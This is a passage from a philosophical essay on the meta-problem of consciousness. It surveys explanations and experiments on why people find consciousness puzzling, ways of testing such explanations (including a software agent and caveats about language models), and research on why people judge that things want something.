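Papineau (2019), in *Response to Chalmers’ ‘The Meta-Problem of Consciousness’*, agrees that a gap between concepts is a highly implausible explanation of the intuitions, even though he is a materialist. He had earlier proposed a more specific explanation, the antipathetic fallacy, which Kammerer (2018) discusses in *Is the Antipathetic Fallacy Responsible for the Intuition that Consciousness is Distinct from the Physical?* Thinking about pain in terms of how it feels often involves a faint version of the feeling, whereas thinking about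 nerve fibres doesn't. People notice that the thought about nerves leaves the feeling out, and mistakenly conclude that the nerves leave it out too. This is mind projection, because people mistake a difference between two thoughts for a difference between two things.

The explanation as I just worded it isn't topic-neutral, because it mentions feelings. A materialist could say instead that one thought reactivates part of the brain's machinery for pain and the other doesn't.

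Sundström (2008), in *Is the Mystery an Illusion?*, objects that the account predicts an impression of difference where people have none. Suppose someone says that pain is her brother's least favourite state. She can think of pain by recalling how it feels, while the words "my brother's least favourite state" needn't bring any feeling to mind. Yet nobody thinks these must be two different states. Papineau has defended his account against this objection, and Kammerer has criticised the defence. Chalmers considers the fallacy one of the least promising explanations, partly because philosophers easily avoid such mistakes elsewhere.

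### Simple qualities

A proposal by the philosopher Derk Pereboom accounts better for the comparison to belief. It builds on an explanation of why colours seem to be simple qualities of objects. The visual system needs to register that two ripe tomatoes are alike, but it has no information about the physics of the complicated ways they reflect light. It can do this efficiently by giving each surface a position on three scales, from red to green, from blue to yellow and from dark to light. Because these scales are separate from those for size, shape and location, redness seems to be a quality additional to a tomato's physical properties, although the system would work equally well if no object had any such quality.

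Introspection may work similarly. The brain needs to register that today's headache resembles yesterday's and differs from a burn, but it can't inspect its own neurons. So it labels each state with a simple quality, and the person notices this quality, which appears in no description of neurons. A belief doesn't need a label because the brain can identify it by its content, for example that the cat is on the mat. This would explain why headaches seem more mysterious than beliefs.

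The difficulty is that many philosophers deny that experiences seem to have inner qualities of their own. When you look at a leaf, the green seems to belong to the leaf. You find in yourself only your awareness of the green, and your visual system has already represented that green.

Chalmers therefore combines simple qualities with simple relations. Seeing a leaf involves a long chain of causes, but the brain represents it as just being aware of green. Belief is also a complicated relation that the brain could represent as a simple one, so he needs something more to distinguish perception from belief. He suggests that perception, unlike belief, gives people a sense of acquaintance, as if the quality and their awareness of it were directly present to them.

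This may describe the difference correctly, but it doesn't explain the sense of acquaintance. Chalmers admits that in some respects his account is less an explanation than a fuller statement of what needs explaining. By Yudkowsky's standard, the walkthrough still contains a confusing step.

### How many people find consciousness puzzling

All these proposals assume that the intuitions are common. Chalmers adopted this as a working assumption and said he would be delighted to see researchers test it.

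In 2018 Sara Gottlieb and Tania Lombrozo published experiments in which people judged whether science would one day fully explain various phenomena. The more a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less people expected science to explain it. But Justin Sytsma and Eyuphan Ozdemir pointed out that the average answer was still optimistic for the vast majority of items. Both findings can be right, since people may think experience is harder to explain than digestion and still expect scientists to explain it.

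Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, tested the central intuitions more directly. Participants, whom he recruited online, rated two statements about a brain region that is active when people feel pain. One said that neural activity there fully explains the properties of pain, and the other that the feeling of pain is just that activity. Three of his four studies gave these results:

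| Participants | What they read beforehand | Agreed that it fully explains pain | Agreed that pain is just that activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | Findings linking pain to the region | 81% | 79% |
| 64 | The same findings, half of them, or nothing | 81% | 77% |
| 60 | A text saying that the relation is controversial | 47% | 57% |

In the study with 58 people, participants also rated the parallel statements about water and H₂O, and their agreement did not differ significantly. In the study with 64, participants agreed somewhat more with the statements about water, and how much they had read made no difference.

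Díaz asked the 60 people who had read about a controversy to justify their answers. Some of those who denied that pain is just neural activity thought that pain is something more, while others thought only that neuroscience was at an early stage. He and two other readers put fifteen answers in each group, with some in both, but they often disagreed about how to classify an answer.

A fourth study, with 119 people, asked why some people have these intuitions. On a scale that combined four statements, 41% leaned towards seeing a problem and 48% leaned away from it. People who rated the science as poor, or thought it had much more to discover, were more likely to see a problem. People who did well on trick questions (such as what place you are in if you overtake the runner in second place) were no more likely to see one, and neither were those who scored high on a measure of attention to their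 own feelings. Díaz concludes that problem intuitions aren't widespread, and that they arise from doubts about the science rather than from the nature of consciousness.

The evidence for the first conclusion is better than the evidence for the second. Someone already convinced that pain can't be neural activity might rate research connecting the two as poor, so the conviction could cause the low rating rather than result from it. Díaz considered this and checked whether attention to one's feelings explained the link, and found that it didn't. But he measured attention by agreement with statements such as "Being in touch with emotions is essential", which is a poor sign of how closely someone has considered what pain is like.

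The first conclusion also depends on wording. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 119 participants' average agreement was 4.24 with the statement that neural activity fully explains the properties of pain, and 4.33 with the statement that it can't explain what it is like to feel pain. On average they leaned very slightly towards both, though individuals who agreed with one tended to disagree with the other. People may also agree with a statement that still seems odd to them, as someone who has measured the Müller-Lyer lines will say they are equal though they still look unequal.

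An experiment by Sytsma and Edouard Machery raises a different doubt, about whether most people have the philosophers' concept of experience. Philosophers mostly denied that a robot could see red or feel pain. Non-philosophers also tended to deny that it could feel pain, but generally agreed that it could see red. Chalmers answers that "see" can simply mean "detect", while "feel pain" more readily suggests an experience.

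In *The “Hard Problem of Consciousness” Arises from Human Psychology*, the psychologist Iris Berent (2023) accepts that people have problem intuitions but traces them to two general biases. These are dualism, the tendency to think of minds as separate from bodies, and essentialism, the tendency to think that a person's essence lies within her body. People expect an experience to transform someone if it affects her essence. Seeing a colour involves the eyes and so seems bodily, which makes Mary's first sight of red seem momentous. Knowing how colour vision works seems to belong to an immaterial mind, so it seems to change her less. If this is right, people are impressed by what happens to Mary because they think of it as physical, although philosophers use her story to argue that experience isn't physical.

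In *Consciousness isn't "hard"*, Berent (2024) reports experiments in which people sometimes, depending on the scenario, treated consciousness as something that registers in the brain. She told Medical Xpress (2024) that consciousness could well seem mysterious because of how people see it, not because of what it is. She infers that people's intuitions that consciousness is hard to explain can't be trusted to show what it is. That follows if the biases behind those intuitions would produce them whether or not consciousness was physical, which seems likely for general habits of thought.

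Her account also weakens Chalmers's comparison with belief. She holds that knowledge and beliefs seem more ethereal to people than perceptions do, whereas he says that his beliefs don't seem non-physical in the way his experiences do. Perhaps beliefs seem less bodily and experiences seem harder to explain. But if ordinary people and philosophers are puzzled by different things, one mechanism may not explain both puzzles.

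### If some people are never puzzled

Explanations that rely on how every brain works have trouble accounting for people who find nothing puzzling about consciousness. Irvine (2019), in *Explaining variation within the meta-problem*, points out that everyone presumably perceives colours and introspects in much the same way. If these processes inevitably produced problem intuitions, everyone would have them. She thinks the cause is more likely to be something that varies between people, such as styles of thinking, academic commitments or habits of weighing information.

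Kammerer objected that some people keep their problem intuitions for life, however many arguments they hear, and that this suggested a deeper cause. Irvine replied that a trait can vary between people and still be very hard for any one of them to change.

She thinks that variation is a bigger problem for realists, who believe that phenomenal consciousness exists as it seems to, than for illusionists. A realist wants to say that people find consciousness puzzling because of what it is really like. But the more closely he ties the intuitions to consciousness, the harder it is to explain how someone could be conscious and not have them. An illusionist can attribute the intuitions to any cause that varies from person to person.

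The realist can reasonably reply that a shared mechanism may need a prompt. Everyone uses vague words, but hardly anyone is troubled by heaps until somebody takes the grains away one at a time. Díaz's participants likewise became more doubtful after reading that the relation between pain and the brain is controversial. Irvine also notes that people who share an intuition may give it different weight, so we would still need to explain why it persuades only some of them that there is a serious problem.

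### What a solution would show

Keith Frankish and Daniel Dennett are illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness, or its seemingly special character, is an introspective illusion. Dennett compares this illusion to a folder icon on a computer screen, which helps people use the machine even though there is no folder inside. *Intuition-Driven Navigation of the Hard Problem of Consciousness* (Sękowski and Rorot, 2021) illustrates the view with the Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations. The drawing contains no depth cues, and the brain switches between two interpretations of it. Once psychologists have explained the switching, they don't also have to explain a flip in the drawing, because the drawing never changes. Illusionists expect the hard problem to disappear in the same way once we know why people think they have phenomenal consciousness.

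Chalmers argues that only strong illusionism, the view that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist, could dissolve the hard problem. Weak illusionists say that consciousness exists but lacks some features it seems to have, such as being non-physical. Chalmers thinks some version of weak illusionism is almost certainly true. For example, it seems to people that they see their whole surroundings in detail, but they don't. Yet someone who learns that pain is physical can still ask why there is something it is like to be in pain.

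The case for strong illusionism is the debunking argument applied to consciousness. If people would believe they were conscious whether or not they were, the belief seems to lose its support. Chalmers has three replies.

His first reply is that an experience is part of any belief about it. Your belief that you are in pain partly consists of the pain, so a zombie could say the same words without having the same belief. A mechanism that explains the words doesn't fully explain the belief. But the argument from coincidence is about intuitions, which he defines as dispositions to judge and report, and he concedes that this reply doesn't answer it.

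He also holds that acquaintance with an experience justifies beliefs about it, whatever caused them. His own explanation of the problem intuitions weakens this claim, because it includes a *sense* of acquaintance, which an illusionist can say people would have without being acquainted with anything.

His remaining reply is that consciousness may realise the processes that produce the intuitions, as transistors realise the steps of a chess program. A programmer can explain why the program moved its queen without mentioning transistors, and an explanation of the intuitions could likewise leave out consciousness even if the intuitions causally depend on it. He finds this reply the most promising, but admits that the structure of the processes still seems to explain the intuitions by itself, so it looks lucky that consciousness realises those processes.

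Altogether he describes six ways to react to the meta-problem:

| Position | Relation between consciousness and the processes behind the intuitions | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No solution | No topic-neutral account of the processes is possible | It is unclear how this could be so |
| Correlation | Consciousness accompanies them but has no effect on them | The intuitions seem to be right only by luck |
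| Realisation | Consciousness does the causal work in them | Something else could apparently have done the same work |
| Strong illusionism | They represent a consciousness that doesn't exist | Nobody ever feels pain |
| Lower-level identity | Consciousness is the perception or attention that introspection represents | It is still unclear why there is something it is like |
| Higher-level identity | Consciousness is the introspective representation itself | It confuses a representation with what it represents |

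In a passage that Chalmers quotes, Yudkowsky sharply criticizes the correlation view, saying it implies that a philosopher's papers on consciousness just happen to be right, "by a separate and additional miracle". Chalmers thinks most realists face a milder version of this complaint.

Chalmers argues that strong illusionism is false because it implies that no one feels pain, and people sometimes do. An illusionist will reply that her theory predicts he would find it obvious that people feel pain. He agrees, but says his evidence is that people feel pain, not that he finds it obvious. If illusionism and realism predict his conviction equally well, the conviction is no evidence for either. Illusionists and realists disagree about whether he has any evidence besides the conviction, and explaining how the conviction arises doesn't settle that.

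Papineau thinks that ordinary materialism has a better answer, which accepts both that pain exists and that it is physical. As White (2021) explains in *The Hard Problem Isn’t Getting Any Easier*, Papineau holds that identities have no explanation. Nobody can explain why Mark Twain was Samuel Clemens, only why some people thought they were two men. If pain is a brain state, then asking why the brain state gives rise to pain wrongly assumes that they are two things.

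This would dissolve the hard problem without strong illusionism, but it requires good evidence that pain is a brain state. As with Kripke's argument about pain, the impression that pain and the brain state differ counts against their identity until someone explains it away. Papineau explains it by the antipathetic fallacy, so Sundström's objection matters here too.

White doubts that the meta-problem can decide among these positions. Realists, materialists and strong illusionists can each explain why a person says that consciousness is puzzling, and he thinks we can't tell which explanation is correct without already having a view on the hard problem. Sękowski and Rorot add that people's views about intuitions in general settle much of the question in advance. Someone who thinks intuitions are just opinions has little reason to give weight to intuitions about consciousness, while someone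 who thinks introspection gives privileged access to the mind has good reason to.

Even so, the meta-problem can count against particular theories. Chalmers argues that whatever produces consciousness should also help to produce judgments about it. Integrated information theory identifies the basis of consciousness with a measure of how much a system integrates information. On this theory, two systems can perform the same computations and make the same reports even if one scores high on this measure and the other scores zero. The measure therefore doesn't seem essential to explaining why people say they are conscious, which is some reason to doubt the theory. White accepts that solutions to the hard problem can fail in this way, but does not accept that the meta-problem eliminates any of the main positions.

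### Why illusionism is hard to accept

Many students who learn that tomatoes only reflect light of certain wavelengths easily accept that the redness they seem to see isn't really on the surface. Almost nobody who is told that they have never felt pain accepts it as easily. If the brain attributes simple qualities to tomatoes and to its own states for the same reasons, we would expect people to give up both beliefs equally easily.

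Kammerer calls the problem of explaining this resistance the illusion meta-problem. It resembles Greenough's requirement to explain why a paradox has resisted treatment for so long. According to Chalmers, Kammerer's answer is that people understand an illusion as a state that affects them just as a correct perception would, although the thing they seem to perceive isn't there. A traveller who sees a mirage has the same kind of visual experience as one who sees a lake. But correctly perceiving a pain would involve feeling it, so an illusion of pain would also involve feeling pain. The claim that pain is an illusion therefore seems to contradict itself.

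Chalmers agrees that this accounts for some of the resistance, since people often object that illusionism is incoherent. But an illusionist can avoid the contradiction by saying that the illusion is only a false judgment. She can also drop the word "illusion" and say that nobody has any experiences, and people find that just as hard to believe.

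## How to tell a working explanation from a plausible story

Almost everyone who hears the case for illusionism keeps wondering about pain. By Yudkowsky's standard, that counts against the case. He writes in *Dissolving the Question* that you haven't dissolved a question if you still feel vaguely dissatisfied or suspect that someone has fast-talked you. When you have dissolved it, he says, the feeling is unmistakable. He compares it to waking up, because people who are awake know they are, even though they don't know they are dreaming when they dream.

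He admits that someone who thinks she has finished may be wrong, just as people sometimes dream that they have woken up. So even on his own terms, feeling finished can't confirm an explanation, though the absence of that feeling is supposed to be enough to reject one.

### Overrated understanding

Most people think they know how a zipper works until they have to explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil tested this in experiments published in 2002. Participants learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, tried to answer a question that required understanding the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings were lower.

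People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots or procedures (such as cooking pasta). One likely reason is that someone who doesn't know a capital finds out as soon as she tries to name it, but she can go years without trying to explain how a zipper works.

People probably overrate their understanding of cognitive algorithms, as they do with other mechanisms. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people may confuse knowing what a device does with knowing how its parts do it. A reader of Yudkowsky's account of free will may know what the label "reachable" is for without knowing how a brain would apply it. His homework exercise, in which readers write out every step, is therefore a better safeguard against this mistake than his test, which relies on feeling.

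### Irrelevant detail

In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008) studied which explanations people find satisfying. Participants read short descriptions of psychological findings, each followed by an explanation. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that these people have trouble setting aside their own point of view. The bad one, that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, only repeated the finding. Other participants read the same explanations with a remark about brain scans and frontal lobe circuits, which added nothing to the logic.

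The participants were 81 adults with no training in neuroscience, students on a neuroscience course, and experts. All three groups preferred good explanations to bad ones. But the untrained adults and the students also preferred explanations that mentioned the brain, especially when the explanations were bad. The experts didn't share this preference.

Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor report in *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* that researchers have since replicated the finding. The finding concerns words rather than pictures, and *The Seductive Allure of “Seductive Allure”* (2015) finds little evidence for the related and popular idea that brain images are unusually persuasive.

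According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people also prefer explanations that are longer, list more causes, or give the phenomenon an empty label. The kind of account Yudkowsky wants will usually be long and have many steps, and will often mention the brain. These features don't make the account wrong, but readers will probably find it more satisfying than its evidence justifies. The category network, with its diagrams and technical terms, is an example.

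### Insight about something else

The feeling Yudkowsky describes resembles what psychologists call an aha moment, a sudden feeling of pleasure and certainty about a new idea. *The dark side of Eureka* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this feeling could make an unrelated claim seem true. In an example from Indiana Public Media (2023), participants read "ithlium is the lightest of all metals", unscrambled the first word to get "lithium", and rated how true the statement was. The 300 participants rated statements as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the statements were false. The effect was especially strong when they reported an aha moment.

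A larger study, *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues, 2022), used fifteen claims that nobody can easily check. A participant might see "Free will is a powerful ____" above the letters "oinliusl", with fifteen seconds to find the word "illusion". She then saw the whole sentence, rated it from 1 (definitely false) to 12 (definitely true), and said whether she had had an aha moment while solving the anagram.

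The researchers ran this twice, with 443 and then 434 people in the anagram groups they analysed. In a second experiment, they made some participants wait ten seconds between solving the anagram and seeing the claim. The average ratings were:

| Experiment | Claim appeared | Rating with an aha moment | Rating without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With the anagram | 7.21 | 6.35 |
| First, repeated | With the anagram | 7.34 | 6.52 |
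| Second | With the anagram | 7.54 | 6.60 |
| Second | Ten seconds after the anagram | 6.20 | 6.02 |

The middle of the scale is 6.5, so an aha moment moved the average from roughly undecided to slightly in favour. The effect is small, and participants reported their aha moments only after rating the claim, so the rating might have influenced the report. The researchers argue against this, partly because aha moments were about as common for the most believable claims as for the least believable. One of their predictions also failed, because among correctly solved anagrams the aha moment didn't make a significantly larger difference without the delay than with it.

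Solving an anagram is no evidence for a claim about free will, but people seem to have transferred some of their certainty about the solved word to the claim. Something similar could happen to a reader who suddenly sees how Yudkowsky's Network 2 works. She may feel that she has also understood why people argue about falling trees, but understanding the network doesn't show that human brains work like it.

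Aha moments do carry information. In the first sample, participants solved 37% of the anagrams, 23% with an aha moment and 14% without one. Aha moments occurred on 36% of all the anagrams, so a participant had solved about 64% of those that gave her the feeling and 22% of the rest. But more than a third of the correct solutions came without an aha moment, and more than a third of the aha moments came without a correct solution. (Some of the latter may have come when the answer appeared on the screen.)

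Other experiments have found that incorrect solutions tend to feel weaker. *What about False Insights?* reports that people felt less pleasure and certainty about them. *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming* found the same when researchers deliberately produced false insights by priming people with related words, then giving them anagrams that looked like a word they now expected. So someone might, in principle, learn to tell strong insights from weak ones. But people who dissolve philosophical questions rarely get the kind of feedback that anagram solvers get by checking the letters.

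Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) use the term "insight fallacy" for concluding that an idea must be true solely because it came with an experience of insight. In an extreme example, the mathematician John Nash, who suffered from delusions, said he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they had come to him in the same way as his mathematical ones.

### Appearances that outlast their explanation

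The other half of Yudkowsky's test is that a lingering feeling means the work is unfinished. The Müller-Lyer lines seem to be a counterexample, since they still look unequal to people who have studied the explanations. The lines look equal while you cover the arrowheads and fins with your fingers, but unequal again when you uncover them.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor took such cases to show that the processes behind vision don't have access to most of what a person believes. If he is right, no explanation of the illusion could make it disappear, because the explanation would only give you another belief. A correct account should then predict that the illusion persists.

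In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant argued that reasoning also produces illusions of this kind, and that they persist even after a philosopher has exposed them. One of his examples is the thought that the world must have had a beginning in time. When we investigate an event, it is a good rule to look for the condition behind it, then for the condition behind that. But people mistake this rule for a fact about the world and assume that the whole series of conditions must exist. Kant describes this as mistaking something subjective for something objective, which is very close to what Yudkowsky calls mind projection. As Chalmers mentions, Kant also attributed the intuition that the self is a simple substance to such an illusion.

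Kant compared these illusions to the rising moon, which looks larger near the horizon even to an astronomer who isn't deceived. Yudkowsky could accept this and reply that his test is whether the question lingers, not the appearance. The astronomer doesn't wonder whether the moon shrinks as it climbs, just as people who have measured the lines stop wondering which is longer.

This reply works well for the moon and the lines, but less well for the falling tree, where the urge to ask is what needs explaining. If the central unit of Network 2 produces that urge, learning about networks shouldn't remove it, since the unit receives signals only from the features. Yudkowsky says that no feeling of confusion is left once you understand the process. That may be true of him, but his model doesn't explain why the feeling would go away.

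It might be better to ask what someone does about the urge. A person who has measured the lines wouldn't pay to have them measured again. Similarly, if Barry still feels a slight pull towards the question about the tree but wouldn't make any effort to learn the answer, he has arguably stopped treating it as a question.

A lingering doubt is still a good reason to look for a missing step. Someone dissatisfied with Chalmers's account of why consciousness seems mysterious can point to the sense of acquaintance, which he describes without explaining. If she can't connect her doubt to any step, it may just be the original intuition persisting. The test also can't work for people who never felt the question's pull, such as the reader who found the Pluto debate close to nonsensical, because even a bad explanation would leave them with no lingering question.

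### Details the account was not built to fit

A better test is whether the account correctly predicts something about the intuition that its author didn't have in mind. Yudkowsky designed the category network to explain why people ask whether an odd object is *really* a blegg. A researcher could test whether it also predicts how compelling people find that question for different objects, which he wasn't trying to explain.

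Suppose she shows people objects with four features, using the earlier figures of 0.95 and 0.05. For an object with two blegg features and two rube features, the network gives a probability of 0.5 that it is a blegg. With three blegg features and one rube feature, the odds are 361 to 1 and the probability is 0.997. If people weight the features equally, the question should feel much more open for the first object than for the second. But if people weight the features differently, as Albert and Barry do, each person should feel sure about the first object and disagree with others about it. The experiment could also show which reading of the model is better. If the question felt just as open for a perfectly typical blegg, that would count against both readings.

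The researcher should write down these predictions before she sees any answers, because it is easy to believe afterwards that an account implied whatever happened. In *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, Heck (2026) recommends formal models and preregistration, which means recording the hypotheses and planned analyses in advance. A formal model helps because once someone has chosen the weights, the network gives 0.997 whether or not that suits the theory.

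### Who lacks the intuition

An explanation that names a cause for an intuition should predict that people without that cause won't have the intuition. One explanation of the Müller-Lyer illusion is that people who grow up among buildings learn to interpret the fins and arrowheads on its lines as the corners of rooms and walls. They would then see one line as further away, and so as longer. If that is right, people who grow up without square corners should see little or no difference between the lines.

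In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and two colleagues reported testing the illusion in many societies. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, were among the most susceptible, while San foragers in the Kalahari were hardly susceptible. These results strongly supported the explanation. But in 2015 Pawan Sinha's research group reported that children in India who had been blind from birth saw the illusion almost as soon as surgeons gave them sight, before they had time to learn about corners by looking at them. Experience with buildings may affect the strength of the illusion, but it can't be the whole cause.

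The same test applies to consciousness. If people see a hard problem because they trust their first impressions, those who do well on trick questions should see it less often. Díaz found that they didn't. With 119 participants, he could have missed a small difference, though probably not a large one.

### Changing the cause

Researchers can also change the proposed cause and see whether the intuition changes. Covering the fins is a simple example. The anagram experiment used a ten-second delay because the researchers thought the feeling of insight had to coincide with the claim to affect the ratings. When they separated the two, the aha moment made almost no difference.

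This kind of test has also exposed a plausible story in research on how people overrate their understanding. For two decades, researchers assumed that people who try to explain how a zipper works then rate their understanding lower because they notice gaps in their knowledge of zippers. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* reports three preregistered studies in which people explained one thing and rated their knowledge of another. After trying to explain how a zipper works, people also said they knew less about how snow forms.

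Gaps in their knowledge of zippers can't explain that. Perhaps a failed explanation makes people more modest in general, or changes how they use the rating scale. The original finding that ratings fall still stands, but the usual explanation was at best incomplete, even though it seemed obvious enough that people accepted it for twenty years.

### A program that reports ineffable colours

Another test is to build a program that follows the account and see whether it produces the intuition. *A Software Agent Illustrating Some Features of an Illusionist Account of Consciousness* (Muehlhauser 2017) describes an attempt to do this for some intuitions about experience. Muehlhauser chose the theories, which came from Chalmers, Kammerer and others, and Buck Shlegeris wrote the code.

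The agent "experiences" a colour when someone gives it a number from 0 to 255. It stores the number in memory, but the part of the program that reasons can't read the number. That part uses Z3, a program that proves theorems in formal logic, and has information only about how far apart the colours are. It has no information about why it can't read the numbers.

Suppose the agent experiences colours 20, 21 and 180. The first differs from the second by 1 and from the third by 160, so if you ask which one the first is more like, the agent correctly answers the second. But if you ask whether the first colour is 20, it says it doesn't know. It judges that each colour has a definite value but can't say what the value is, much as people can say that red is closer to orange than to blue but can't say what red is like.

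Suppose a second agent has every number reversed, so that it stores 235, 234 and 75. The differences are still 1, 160 and 159, so the two agents would answer every question about similarity the same way. When the first agent learns that other agents also talk about colours and agree about which ones are similar, it concludes that their colours might be inverted relative to its own. This resembles the human intuition that someone else might see green where you see red.

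The agent also judges that it can be mistaken about the world but not about what it has experienced. To produce this judgment, Shlegeris programmed a version of Kammerer's explanation of why an illusion of experience seems contradictory.

The agent showed that these explanations are specific enough to run as a program. The judgment that colours are indescribable can come from one part of a program being unable to read what another part has stored, so it doesn't require any indescribable property. A reader who doubts this can check the code, which isn't possible with most theories of consciousness.

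But Muehlhauser, understandably, didn't think the agent was a compelling answer to critics of illusionism. None of its three judgments is that a physical explanation of its colours would leave something out. Its report that it doesn't know whether a colour is 20 means only that it lacks information, not that it has judged the colour to be non-physical.

Some of the agent's limits come from the logic it uses. Shlegeris explains that first-order logic, the formal language he gave Z3, can't express that one belief is more intuitive than another, or that someone believes a thing by default until she hears an argument against it. He also couldn't express Armstrong's proposed slide from not perceiving that experience is physical to perceiving that it isn't. So the agent can reach a conclusion but can't feel pulled towards one. Z3 also often failed to prove what the two men wanted unless Shlegeris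 worded it in a very specific way, so the results partly reflect his wording.

Even a much better agent would show only that a certain process is enough to produce the intuition. Human brains might produce it in some other way, just as two chess programs can choose the same move using different calculations. Researchers would still need to test the agent's predictions on people to find out whether people work the same way.

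Muehlhauser had hoped that a series of increasingly elaborate agents would eventually make it hard to name a feature of human consciousness they lacked. He had also guessed that in about a fifth of cases, programming a proposed mechanism would reveal something interesting about it, such as a hidden incoherence. After the project he lowered that estimate. The theorem prover needed a lot of code unrelated to consciousness, and he thought even ten mechanisms would take so long to explain that very few people would read the explanation. He and his colleagues decided not to continue, though they were open to funding others who wanted to.

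### Why a language model is a poor test

Someone still needs to build such an agent, even though language models readily produce paragraphs about how puzzling consciousness is. A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of human writing, which includes philosophy papers, novels and arguments about whether other people see the same red. A model that predicts such writing well will produce expressions of puzzlement when the context calls for them, whether or not it contains anything like a simplified self-model or a hidden store of colours. Its words are therefore very weak evidence that such a mechanism produces the intuition. Developers also train models further on how to answer questions about themselves, which makes the answers even harder to interpret.

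The software agent had no such source to copy, because it had read nothing. Its answers about colour depended on a restriction that Shlegeris deliberately put into the code.

Chalmers argued in 1987 that almost any intelligent machine would say it was conscious and be puzzled about it. A model that had never read about consciousness would be a fairer test of this. If it began to say that its states seemed impossible to describe or explain, it couldn't just be repeating what philosophers had written. The training text would be hard to prepare, because removing the philosophy papers wouldn't be enough. People describe pains, colours and feelings in all kinds of writing, and a model could learn from a love letter or a restaurant review that words don't fully capture experience.

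## Why people judge that a system wants something

A language model may produce sentences about wanting because people write them, but people also attribute wants to things that don't use language. A moth seems to want to reach the lamp, and a robot vacuum cleaner seems to want to get out from under the sofa. A want attribution is the judgment that a person, animal or machine wants something. As with free will, one can ask what mental process produces the judgment without first deciding whether it is correct. Psychologists have made some progress on this by changing what a thing does and seeing whether people judge it differently.

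### Shapes that seem to fight and hide

People can see even pieces of cardboard as wanting things. For *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) made a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that opens like a door. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them to write down what happened.

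Only one person described it almost entirely in geometrical terms. The others described living things, which were people in all but two cases, where they were birds, and 19 told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight. The couple escape, and the first man smashes up the room in a rage. Even the woman who kept to geometry once called the large triangle "he", near the end, when it was moving about alone inside the rectangle.

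Heider and Simmel described the film to their readers with words such as "fight" and "chase" because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too hard to follow. This suggests one reason people think in terms of wants. If the large triangle wants to catch the disc, that one fact explains why it enters the rectangle and why it makes each dash from corner to corner.

People can't tell the motive from a single movement. When the disc enters the rectangle, it might be hiding, looking for something or obeying an order. The researchers told a second group of 36 women to treat the shapes as people, and 33 of them said the disc went in out of fear or for protection. They inferred this from the fight between the two triangles at the time. A third group of 44 saw the film backwards. Nearly all of them still saw people, but their stories varied much more. In one the large triangle was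 a prisoner, and in another a father arguing with his wife about their child.

These women presumably didn't believe that the cardboard triangle in their stories wanted anything, but they weren't just being playful. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) cites later work in which such films gave adults a strong impression of mental states even when the experimenters had told them not to interpret the shapes that way. The impression persists even when people know it is wrong, just as the Müller-Lyer lines still look unequal to people who know they are the same length.

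A more serious limitation is that so much of this research used the same film. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes* points out that many researchers were still showing the original film 75 years later. Heider and Simmel also admitted that their experiments couldn't reveal how people come to see motives in movements.

### A jump over nothing

Experiments with infants clarified the process. In 1995 Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues published *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*. They showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over a block to reach a large circle, and repeated it until the infants lost interest. Then they took the block away. In one new animation the small circle still jumped, with nothing to jump over, and in another it went straight to the large circle.

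Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. These infants looked longer at the jump, although they had already seen it many times and had never seen the straight path. Another group had first watched the same jump with the block out of the way, so the circle had nothing to jump over. Those infants showed no such preference.

Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, mentions several theorists who thought infants rely on cues in the movement itself. But the circle moved the same way for both groups, so its movement alone can't explain why they reacted differently. The infants must also have considered where the block was. They seem to have expected the circle to reach its destination by the shortest route available.

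Baker and his colleagues summarise further studies in which infants between six and twelve months old had similar expectations. The infants could work out any one of the surroundings, the action and the goal from the other two. For example, an infant who sees a shape make a detour towards a goal can expect something to be in the way.

None of this shows that infants attribute wants. Some of the same researchers made this point in *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998), using the joke about why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" mentions only the road, the crossing and the result, while "It wanted to be on the other side" adds a state inside the chicken. They argued that infants start with the first kind of explanation and that children later extend it to include minds. According to Liu and Spelke (2016), children attribute beliefs and desires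 by the age of five, but how the ability begins is still an open question.

When adults say that a thing "wants" something, they may be judging that it is heading for some result, or that it has a mental state that makes it do so. Evidence for the first judgment needn't be equally good evidence for the second.

### Working backwards from actions

The planner in Yudkowsky's account of free will starts with a goal and works out what to do. Baker and his colleagues propose that people who watch someone else run this process in reverse, starting with what the other person does and working out the goal. They call it inverse planning, and they express it with Bayes' rule:

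P(goal | actions, surroundings) ∝ P(actions | goal, surroundings) × P(goal | surroundings)

The last term, the prior, is how likely the goal was before anyone saw the actions. The term before it is how likely those actions would be for someone with that goal, based on a planner that usually takes the most efficient route but sometimes makes mistakes. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the product for each possible goal and then scales the results to add up to 1.

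Suppose you are watching a boat on a lake from too far away to see who is in it. One dock is due east of the boat and another is to the north-east. Every minute the boat moves a short distance either east or north. A pilot heading for the eastern dock (goal A) would go east with a probability of 0.9 each time, and one heading for the north-eastern dock (goal B) would go east with a probability of 0.5. At first you think the two goals are equally likely. Then you see the boat go east three times.

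Goal A: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.365

Goal B: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.063

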